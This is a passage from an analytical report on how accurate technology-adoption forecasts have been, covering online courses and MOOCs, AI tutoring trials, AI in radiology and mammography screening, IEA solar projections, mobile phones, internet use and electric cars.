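### Colleges adopted faster

Paul Peterson, a Harvard political scientist, thought the forecast was out of reach for schools but "deadly accurate" for colleges. In Education Next's *While K–12 Schools Resist, Digital Learning Disrupts Higher Education* (2013), he attributed the difference to competition. College students choose where to enrol and often bring government money with them, while school districts are local monopolies.

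Farmer applied the substitution curve to the share of college students taking an online course, which had grown from 9.6 percent in 2002 to 31.1 percent in 2011. On that curve, the share would reach half in 2015 or 2016. Federal figures, from a different survey, put the share at about 37 percent in autumn 2019. It passed half only in 2020, when the pandemic closed campuses. The curve had fitted ten years of data, but its forecast about three years ahead was four years too early.

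The share of students counted as studying online depends heavily on the period measured. On EdTech's *Alternative View* reports that 51.8 percent of students took at least one online course over the full year 2019–20, although some of those courses moved online because of the pandemic. An autumn count leaves out the many students who take an online course only at another time of year.

Patrick Suppes, who ran Stanford's first computer-taught course in 1966–67, made an earlier forecast that was much further off. He predicted that 15 percent of college students would be taking such courses by 1980. According to Farmer, the share reached 15 percent in 2005.

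### The massive open online courses of 2012

In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor who had led Google's self-driving car project, offered a free online course in artificial intelligence, and 160,000 people signed up. Thrun then founded Udacity, and two Stanford colleagues founded Coursera. Harvard and MIT launched edX in 2012. Anyone could take their courses, known as massive open online courses or MOOCs, without applying or paying.

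Thrun told *Wired* in 2012 that in 50 years there would be only ten institutions in the world delivering higher education. That forecast can't be judged until 2062. Christensen and Horn made one that can be tested sooner, predicting in the *New York Times* in 2013 that the bottom quarter of colleges in every tier would disappear or merge within 10 to 15 years. Christensen also said that year that half of American universities might be bankrupt within 15 years.

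Those forecasts run until 2028. The number of US degree-granting colleges fell about 17 percent, from about 4,700 in 2012–13 to about 3,900 in 2020–21. But for-profit colleges accounted for most of the decline, and there is little sign that MOOCs caused it.

The case for MOOCs rested on the low cost of adding another student. Thrun's Stanford course cost about $1 per student. Farmer reports that a high-quality online course cost $600,000 to $1 million to develop, or $10 or less per student if 100,000 enrolled. The cost per student who finished would be much higher.

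In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente analysed the courses that Harvard and MIT ran on edX from 2012 to 2018. About half the people who registered never opened the course materials. In 2017–18 about 3 percent of participants completed a course, a lower share than a few years earlier. About 7 percent of the people who started in 2016–17 came back the following year. At a 3 percent completion rate, a $1 million course with 100,000 enrolments would cost over $300 for each person who finishes.

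Completion rates are a harsh test of a free course, since many people sign up out of curiosity. Of those who paid for a certificate in 2017–18, 46 percent finished. But a university can't replace its degrees with courses that most students never start. By 2013 Thrun himself doubted that a medium that had a 10 percent success rate and reached only "self-motivated Web-savvy people" would solve higher education's problems.

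The providers survived mostly by selling to people who already had degrees or jobs. Udacity moved into vocational training, and the consultancy Accenture bought it in 2024. 2U, which ran online degrees for universities, bought edX from Harvard and MIT for $800 million in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2024. Coursera went public in 2021 and sells professional certificates, company training and degrees from existing universities.

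### The Horizon Reports

The Horizon Reports provide a longer series of forecasts. From 2004 to 2019, a panel of experts chose technologies for colleges each year and estimated when each would enter mainstream use: within one year, in two to three years, or in four to five. The panel's threshold for adoption was about 20 percent of institutions. Several technologies appeared repeatedly without getting any closer:

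| Technology | Editions | Expected wait in each edition |
|---|---|---|
| Educational games | 2011, 2012, 2013, 2014 | 2–3 years |
| Augmented or mixed reality | 2010, 2011, 2016, 2019 | 2–3 years |
| Virtual assistants | 2014, 2019 | 4–5 years |

Each edition replaced the old date with a later one, as IDC had done for the Tablet PC. Learning analytics, which uses data to spot struggling students, did move closer on schedule at first. The 2011 edition placed it four to five years away, and the 2014 edition placed it within a year. But the 2018 and 2019 editions still placed it within a year.

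The 2019 Horizon Report was the first edition to look back at earlier ones, according to Tecnológico de Monterrey's *The Horizon Report looks back for the first time*. Its "Fail or Scale" section had essays on a few earlier topics, including games, but no overall count of successes and failures. The next edition dropped the adoption dates.

### What lasted after the pandemic

In 2020 schools serving more than 1.6 billion learners closed, and most of those that kept teaching had to do so remotely. If habit and bureaucracy had been the only obstacles to online learning, many schools and students should have stayed online afterwards. In *A Failure to Disrupt*, Reich (2020) called remote learning "a disaster" for most learners and families. The closures were a partly unfair trial of online learning, because teachers had only days to prepare and many children had no quiet place to work.

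College figures show how much of the change lasted:

| Autumn term | US college students taking at least one online course |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 37% |
| 2020 | 73% |
| 2023 | 53% |

The 2023 figure comes from federal data in *Some observations from post-secondary online learning* (Watson, 2025). The share was still 16 percentage points above its 2019 level, so a little under half of the jump had lasted. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the pandemic, because the federal figure had already been rising by about one and a half points a year, enough to add about 6 points by 2023.

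The pandemic also complicates the grading of *Disrupting Class*. The table ignores adoption that didn't last, so it doesn't count spring 2020, when nearly every American high school taught remotely. Counting it would mean the forecast came true one year late, with a delay ratio of 1.1, which easily passes Mullins's 30 percent test. But *Disrupting Class* predicted that students would choose online courses because they were better and cheaper, and most schools went back to classrooms as soon as they could.

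| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Signed error | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film replaces textbooks as the main way of teaching (Edison) | 1925 | 1935 | Not yet | at least +91 years | at least 10 |
| 15% of college students take computer-taught courses (Suppes) | 1966 | 1980 | 2005 | +25 years | 2.8 |
| Half of US high school courses are online (*Disrupting Class*) | 2008 | 2019 | Not yet | at least +7 years | at least 1.6 |
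| Half of US college students take an online course (Farmer) | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 | +4 years | 2.3 |

### Access, use and learning

Forecasters of classroom technology often treat access, use and learning as the same thing. By 2013 more than three-quarters of American school districts offered some online or blended courses, according to estimates that Reilly cites, but only a small minority of their students took one. Students who do take online courses may also learn less. In Michigan in 2019–20, students passed 56 percent of their online courses and 78 percent of their other courses, according to Michigan Virtual's *Michigan's K-12 Virtual Learning Effectiveness Report 2019-20*. This doesn't prove that the online teaching was worse, because many students take online courses after failing the ordinary version.

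Randomised trials avoid that problem by using chance to decide who gets the technology. Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results. Researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led students in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest students gained most.

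*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's online lessons with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, and students seldom used the tutor. The average effect of offering a tutor is roughly the share of students who use it multiplied by how much those students gain. If one student in ten used a tutor and gained 0.26 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.026, which a trial could easily miss. The Tennessee result is therefore weak evidence of how well the tutor teaches a student who uses it regularly. Teachers in Sierra Leone made their tutor part of the lesson, but the Tennessee result shows that installing a tutor in a school isn't enough to make students use it.

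The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026), covered 30 instructors at a US university. It compared sections of the same course and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. The trials involved different ages, subjects and tutors, so they don't show whether AI tutoring works in general. But a forecast of how many students will have an AI tutor could come true without those students learning any more.

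## AI in radiology

*Disrupting Class* relied on teaching software that barely existed in 2008. In radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets X-rays, CT scans and other images, software matched doctors at one important task within seven years of the best-known forecast about the profession, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

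Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would interpret images without human help from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice followed from the prediction only if interpreting images was most of what radiologists did, hospitals adopted the software quickly, and the number of scans didn't grow much. Hinton's expertise in the software didn't extend to these questions about hospitals.

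In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified around 2021, the earlier of Hinton's two dates. If every US programme had followed his advice and stopped taking trainees after his talk, the country would have had roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026.

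### How well the software reads images

Researchers often compare software with radiologists by giving both the same set of old images. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a comparison in which one mammography program outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists. Across several such studies, the software's average AUC was 0.87 and the radiologists' was 0.81. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random image with cancer as more suspicious than a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

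But the software was only about as good as radiologists when researchers compared it with the radiologists' original readings of women who had come in for screening. Test sets contain far more cancers than real screening does, and radiologists may read differently when no patient is waiting for the result. In one test, radiologists with AI support correctly cleared 79 percent of the cancer-free images. At that rate, a programme that screened 1,000 women would call back more than 200 who didn't have cancer, while real programmes in Sweden call back about 15.

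Software can also be less accurate at a new hospital. In 2018 a team led by John Zech used X-rays from two American hospital systems to train a program to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those systems but 0.82 on images from a third. The team found that such programs could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common in one system's images, so a program could score well partly by recognising where an image came from.

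ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, tested software on women as they came in for breast screening. One radiologist working with AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AI alone found 2 percent fewer than two radiologists, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The capability date for reading screening mammograms is therefore about 2023, at least in Sweden. Hinton's forecast looks quite good if it covered only this task:

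| What Hinton's forecast meant | Happened | Error if due in 2021 | Error if due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches radiologists at reading screening mammograms | 2023 | +2 years (delay ratio 1.4) | −3 years (delay ratio 0.7) |
| AI outperforms radiologists on all kinds of scan | Not yet shown | at least +5 years (at least 2) | Date only just reached |

The narrow version of Hinton's prediction barely passes Mullins's 30 percent test if we use the ten-year date. This reading is generous because Hinton said AI would outperform radiologists, not just match them.

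There is much less evidence for most other products. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

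### Clearances, use and jobs

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. About 96 percent had come through a route that requires the maker to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial.

Clearances show which products companies may sell, but not whether hospitals use them. In a 2024 European Society of Radiology survey of its members, 48 percent of respondents were using AI, up from 20 percent in 2018. Fewer than 600 members responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. Companies' own figures can be unreliable too. Vara (2026), a Berlin company, says its software powers more than half of Germany's breast screening programme, but Constantin (2026), in *Vara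 wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, found that the company's market-share figures differed across three documents.

Radiologists' jobs and pay grew at the same time as the number of AI devices:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorised by the FDA in a year, all specialties | 18 (2016) | 335 (2025) |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota | About 260 (2016) | 400 (2025) |
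| Average US radiologist's pay | About $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) |

The Mayo figures come from Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, and the pay figures come from an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000. US prices rose by roughly 36 percent over the decade, which accounts for most of the increase in Mousa's figures. Real pay rose by about 9 percent.

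Mousa also reports that vacancy rates were at record highs in 2025. In 2026 US programmes offered 1,478 training places in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5 percent more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Fewer people applied, which could mean some medical students are worried about AI, but most places still filled. Diagnostic programmes that start straight after medical school filled 148 of their 156 places, according to AuntMinnie (2026).

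Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortfall at about 600, compared with a workforce of 2,920. Software that reads images doesn't do the technologists' job, but this shortage limits how many scans there are to read.

### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

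Most radiology programs look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules on a chest CT. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. False alarms would also add up, and somebody would have to check each one. If a hospital ran 30 independent programs on a healthy patient's scan and each was right 98.5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 36 percent.

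Interpreting images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, so software that did all of it would still leave about two-thirds of the work. Radiologists spend the rest of their time supervising scans, deciding how to carry them out, discussing results with other doctors, and teaching.

Payment is another obstacle. American insurers generally pay a fee for a doctor to interpret a scan. A hospital that let software write the report alone would usually lose that fee, and one that used software to help its radiologists would often have to pay for it out of existing income.

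Insurers are also wary of covering automated diagnosis, because a faulty program can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a careless radiologist harms only their own patients. Keeping a radiologist in charge gives the hospital a second check and leaves a doctor responsible for the report. Mousa adds that a company must get new approval when it retrains a program, although the FDA now lets companies get some updates approved in advance.

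Faster reading can also increase the number of scans. Doctors are more likely to order one if the result will come back the same day. Suppose each scan takes 15 minutes of a radiologist's time, of which 5 are spent reading the image, and AI cuts the reading time by a third. The total falls to 13 minutes and 20 seconds, a saving of only 11 percent. If the number of scans then rises by 20 percent, a hospital that had 100 radiologists needs 107. More generally:

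$$\text{radiologists needed} = 100\,(1 - sc)(1 + g)$$

Here, s is the share of the job spent reading scans, c is the cut in reading time, and g is the growth in scans. The formula assumes the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans.

| Share of job spent reading | Cut in reading time | Growth in scans | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | One-third | None | 89 |
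| One-third | One-third | 20% | 107 |
| All | One-third | 20% | 80 |
| One-third | All | 20% | 80 |

Growth of 20 percent over a decade is less than 2 percent a year. AI need not be the cause, because older populations need more scans. Some AI tools save a lot of time without threatening anyone's job. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped build one that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

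Radiologists are thriving in a job that looked especially exposed to AI. Gans compares them to a canary in a coal mine and takes their success as a reason to worry less about other jobs. But their experience is weak evidence about jobs where AI can do most of the work, because for most kinds of scan, radiologists haven't yet faced software that could do all of the interpreting.

### The MASAI trial

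The strongest evidence that AI can reduce the need for radiologists comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to Springer Medicine.

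| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

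The first three rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from the final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson). Radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers.

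The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because radiologists had missed some of these cancers at screening. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did. Some of the extra cancers found at screening with AI might never have caused harm. They included 23 more cases of in situ cancer, which hasn't spread into surrounding tissue, though about half of these were high-grade.

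One explanation for growing employment is that faster reading leads to more scans. That applies less directly to MASAI, because the number of screening mammograms depends mainly on which women the health service invites. Governments can still use the time saved to invite more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that recent guidelines recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies, and that screening programmes are already short of radiologists.

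The 44 percent saving doesn't apply to the whole profession. The figure is for readings, not hours, and the mammograms left for two radiologists may take longer than average. Most of the saving came from removing the second reader, but in the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. South Korea also uses single reading, and a study there found that radiologists detected 13.8 percent more cancers with AI, but every mammogram still needed a radiologist.

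Some screening programmes already use AI routinely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI in Denmark cut the reading workload by 33.5 percent and reduced false alarms from 2.39 to 1.63 percent of women screened. Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis of the MASAI trial, said its results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload and free them for other tasks, according to AJMC.

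In September 2026 Vara received the first European clearance for software that can report a mammogram without a radiologist reading it. Constantin reports that the clearance applies only to organised screening and only to images that the software classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read the others. Vara estimates that about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could greatly reduce radiologists' reading work. However, Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software.

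### What general models change

The newest products are starting to remove one of these obstacles, the need for a separate program for each finding. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software looks for lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other problems (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

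Other companies want software to write the first draft of a report. The FDA has given two such products breakthrough status, which speeds up its review but doesn't allow sales. Aidoc's would cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays, according to Reuter (2026) in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the second designation in late November. Mesko found no device on the FDA's list in September that used generative AI, the kind that writes text.

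Software that drafts reports could save more time than software that detects one finding, but the radiologist still has to look at the scan to check the draft. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the software's mistakes. The radiologist who signs the report also keeps the fee and the legal responsibility.

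## Solar power and mobile phones: adoption faster than forecast

Most of the bankers, carmakers and education reformers who set dates for their technologies set them too early. Forecasters of solar power and mobile phones set theirs too late, some by more than a decade. Doubling every predicted wait, a lesson someone might have drawn from Mondex, would have made the solar forecasts worse.

### The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts

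For about twenty years, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made projections for solar power that were far too low in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Planners and investors rely on the report, and climate modellers often use its scenarios to calibrate their own.

| Outlook | Forecast | When it happened | Signed error | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
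| 2000 | 18 GW of solar capacity by 2020 | 2009 | −11 years | 0.45 |
| 2010 | 180 GW by 2024 | January 2015 | −9 years | 0.36 |
| 2011 | 740 TWh of solar electricity a year by 2035 | 2020 | −15 years | 0.38 |
| 2018 | More solar capacity than wind by 2025 | 2021 | −4 years | 0.43 |

Gigawatts (GW) measure the most power panels can produce at once, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the electricity they generate over time. The four forecasts come from Energy Bulletin, pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) and PV Tech's *Solar ‘charging ahead’ but ‘unprecedented’ investment action required, IEA warns*. All four fail Mullins's 30 percent test because the events they predicted happened too early.

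The IEA's forecasts of yearly solar additions were even further off. In its 2015 outlook, the IEA assumed that the world would add an average of 34.4 GW a year, according to Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, although the world had added 40 GW in 2014. In its 2018 outlook, it expected additions to fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 593 GW in 2024.

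Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern behind these misses. Each new outlook started from the latest, higher sales figure, then projected that sales would stay at about that level. The researcher Christian Breyer made the same complaint in Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*.

The IEA's forecasts were generally reasonable. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Breyer reviewed every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and wrote in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate. But Sven Teske's University of Technology Sydney review, *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020*, found that the agency had been too optimistic about nuclear power and carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories.

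The IEA's main scenario assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had announced and no others, so it was not strictly a forecast. CleanTechnica's *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014) found that an IEA scenario with much stronger climate policy had come closer than the main scenario to what happened, especially for wind. New policies therefore explain part of the error. But even Greenpeace, which had good reason to be optimistic about solar, set its figures too low, as Creutzig (2017) points out in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*.

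Creutzig found that the IEA had expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38 percent. At 38 percent a year, capacity grows 25-fold in ten years. At half that rate, 19 percent, it grows almost sixfold.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aircraft became cheaper to build as factories gained experience. Wright's law is the general version of this pattern, in which the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

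$$C(x) = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

Here x is the total produced so far, C is the cost of one unit, and C₀ is the cost when the total was x₀. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost each time x doubles. Creutzig puts it at about 23 percent for solar panels, which makes b about 0.38. If a panel costs $100 when the world has installed 400 GW, it will cost $77 at 800 GW and about $59 at 1,600 GW.

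The law links costs to production instead of to dates, but a forecaster can convert one into the other. If total capacity grows by 38 percent a year, costs should fall by about 11 percent a year:

$$1.38^{-0.38} \approx 0.89$$

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that the cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar plant have each fallen about 12 percent a year since 1990. They argue that forecasters could have predicted cheap solar power much earlier by extending past trends. A few forecasters did this, but hardly anyone paid attention to them.

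Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies by repeatedly using about five years of data to predict later costs, then comparing the predictions with actual costs. Wright's law did about as well as assuming that costs fall by the same percentage every year, because production of most of these products grew fairly steadily. That steady growth also makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from experience. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs cause some of the growth in production.

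Lafond and colleagues used actual production figures when they tested Wright's law. A real forecaster has to predict production too, and the IEA got that prediction wrong.

### Why solar additions did not stay flat

The world had 402 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2017, according to DW. Had it kept adding 97 GW a year, the IEA's figure for 2017, it would have had about 1,080 GW by the end of 2024. At Creutzig's learning rate, that growth alone would have made panels 31 percent cheaper. Forecasting flat additions therefore meant assuming that a price cut of almost a third would attract no extra buyers. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) reports that total capacity actually reached 1,852 GW and that solar supplied 7 percent of the world's electricity.

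The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* responded to the agency's critics. The solar market had grown by 27 percent a year for five years, and continuing at that rate would mean adding more than 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The agency doubted this would happen, because China had accounted for three-quarters of recent growth and the targets of the five biggest markets together required only about 70 GW a year. It also argued that solar power becomes less valuable as more of it arrives at midday, and that yearly additions of onshore wind had fallen two years in a row even though it was cheaper than solar.

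The IEA's objections were sensible, but the trend it rejected was much more accurate than its own scenario. Growth of 27 percent a year from 97 GW gives 517 GW in 2024, 13 percent below the actual 593 GW. The trend was too high for 2020, however, when the world added about 140 GW.

The article also contains evidence against its argument about policy. China raised its solar target for 2020 from 1.8 GW, set in 2008, to 105 GW, set in 2016. Governments raised their targets as panels became cheaper, so the targets were a poor guide to how much solar they would eventually want.

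Wind was a poor comparison because its costs were falling much more slowly than solar's. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines had been getting about 4 percent cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen at all. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and wind about $43.

The IEA has since raised its forecasts sharply. By December 2022 it expected 76 percent more growth in renewable power than it had two years earlier (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). In its 2024 outlook, it projected that solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*).

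In October 2025, however, the agency again forecast a nearly flat market, with almost 600 GW of additions that year and slightly less from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). A flat forecast is easier to defend now than it was in 2018. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their current rates, so growth has to slow before then, though nobody knows how soon.

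### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

According to an often repeated story, AT&T asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many Americans would have mobile phones by 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. The best available source is "Cutting the cord", an October 1999 article in *The Economist*. In that account, the consultants pointed to heavy handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and expensive calls, and their estimate persuaded AT&T to stay out of the market for a time.

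This is weak evidence for the exact number. The article appeared more than fifteen years after the event and cited no document, and McKinsey's report doesn't appear to be public. *The Economist* also gave 900,000 as a worldwide figure, while many later versions apply it to the United States.

The forecast was far too low on either reading, since the United States alone passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987 and had about 109 million at the end of 2000. If McKinsey made the forecast in 1983 and for the United States, its signed error was −13 years and its delay ratio was about 0.24.

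AT&T's decisions are firmer evidence that it underestimated the market. It let its regional companies take the mobile business when the government broke up the group in 1984, then paid more than $11 billion ten years later to re-enter the market by buying McCaw Cellular. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists wireless telephony among the technologies whose success surprised even some of their promoters. By 2018, 95 percent of American adults had a mobile phone, according to Pew Research Center figures in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Mobile phone and internet usage appears to have peaked in the US* (2018).

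The faults that reportedly worried McKinsey were real, but engineers could fix them without anyone else having to change. The first mobile phones could also call any ordinary telephone, so they avoided the problem that held back Mondex, which needed both shoppers and shops to adopt it.

The rapid growth of mobile phones followed a long delay. AT&T proposed a cellular network to the US regulator in 1971, but the first commercial service didn't open until 1983. Anyone who expected mobile phones to spread during the 1970s would have been too early, but the clumsy phones of 1983 could easily have led forecasters to predict too late a date.

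### The internet's moving ceiling

In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), the forecaster Theodore Modis used S-curves to argue that growth in internet use was slowing everywhere. Use stood at 68 percent of the population in the United States, 45 percent in Europe and 8 percent in the rest of the world. A US ceiling of about 72 percent is attributed to Modis, but the paper's abstract gives only the 68 percent already reached. The abstract does state his general forecast that the "boom years" were over.

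Other forecasters also expected slow growth. According to ClickZ's *Internet Penetration*, Jupiter Research predicted that 73 percent of American women and 74 percent of men would be online by 2010. Surveys differ on the starting point, and Pew Internet Project's *Internet Status 2005* (2005) put internet use at only 63 percent of adults.

*America's Internet Plateau* (2026) reports that US internet use reached 92 percent in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023, so the forecast ceiling of 72 percent was about 20 percentage points too low. The forecast for poorer countries was worse. Modis thought significant growth there would have to wait "a couple of decades", but about a third of people in developing countries were online within ten years.

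S-curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling, the level at which growth stops. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 S-curves with a known ceiling and estimated it from partial data. When only the first 5 percent of the growth was visible, the median estimate was about 40 percent of the true ceiling. The estimates tended to be too low until 30 to 40 percent of the growth was visible.

That can't be the main reason for the US error, because by 2005 Modis could see nearly three-quarters of the eventual growth. A more likely explanation is that the ceiling rose. In 2005 going online usually meant buying a computer and paying for a home connection, and many people didn't want to do either. Smartphones later put the internet on a device that nearly everyone already wanted for other reasons.

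### Electric cars and government policy

In his 2018 list, Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. He recalls that many readers thought his predictions were very pessimistic. The share was about 10 percent in the third quarter of 2025, which was unusually high because buyers rushed to claim a $7,500 federal tax credit before it ended on 30 September. Sales dropped sharply afterwards.

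Norway adopted electric cars much faster. Wagenvoort reports that they rose from 22 percent of sales there in 2015 to 80 percent in 2021, though these figures probably include plug-in hybrids. Fully electric cars alone made up 89 percent of sales in 2024. Norwegians could buy the same models as Americans, but their government taxed petrol cars heavily and exempted electric ones from most of those taxes.

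The substitution curve that Christensen used for online courses can show how much difference this makes. Norway's figures imply a slope, k, of 0.44:

$$k = \frac{1}{6}\left(\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.22}{0.78}\right) \approx 0.44$$

At that rate, going from 10 to 30 percent of sales takes about three years, so even if the United States had matched Norway's pace from late 2025, it would not have reached 30 percent until late 2028. Brooks's forecast therefore looks likely to hold, but reading it as a prediction that the share would reach 30 percent in 2027 would probably have been too optimistic.

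A large country can also adopt electric cars quickly, as China did. In 2020 its government set a target for electric cars and plug-in hybrids to make up about 20 percent of new car sales by 2025. Their share passed the target in 2022, for a signed error of −3 years and a delay ratio of 0.4, and reached almost half in 2024. The government had subsidised buyers and required carmakers to produce electric models, and several big cities made it easier to register an electric car than a petrol one.

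The capability date was roughly the same in all three countries, so differences in the technology can't explain a gap of ten years or more in adoption. A country's electric car sales depend partly on its taxes and elections, so forecasting sales means forecasting those too. Averaging across countries hides this dependence. Electric cars made up about 20 percent of sales worldwide in 2024, and Wagenvoort's corrected S-curve projects about 70 percent by 2030. To reach that level, the world would have to move almost as fast as Norway did. Wagenvoort warns that the estimate rests on only 15 years of noisy data and leaves out changes in policy.

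### What forecasters could have seen

Solar panels and mobile phones are small, and factories make them by the million. Manufacturers can improve the design with each new batch, and a customer can start with one. According to research that Wagenvoort cites, such technologies spread faster than large, complex ones like nuclear plants. Forecasters could see this difference in size and complexity from the start. In 2017 the world added 98.9 GW of solar capacity and only 2.7 GW of nuclear, according to DW.

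Falling costs were visible too, at least for solar. Manufacturers had decades of price records by the time the IEA assumed a flat market in 2018. *Disrupting Class* relied on expected cost declines, which are much weaker evidence than measured ones.

Buyers could also act without waiting for many other people to agree. A household could put panels on its roof, and a person could buy a mobile phone even if their friends hadn't. Anyone with a phone can likewise try an AI chatbot. However, solar owners often need permission to connect to the grid and mobile companies need radio licences, and forecasters could have checked those rules in advance.

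Forecasters would have found it much harder to predict how generous government subsidies would be. Creutzig credits Germany's feed-in tariff, which guaranteed solar owners a good price for their electricity, with advancing solar power faster than anyone had anticipated. German electricity customers paid for panels while they were still expensive, which helped bring down the price for everyone else.

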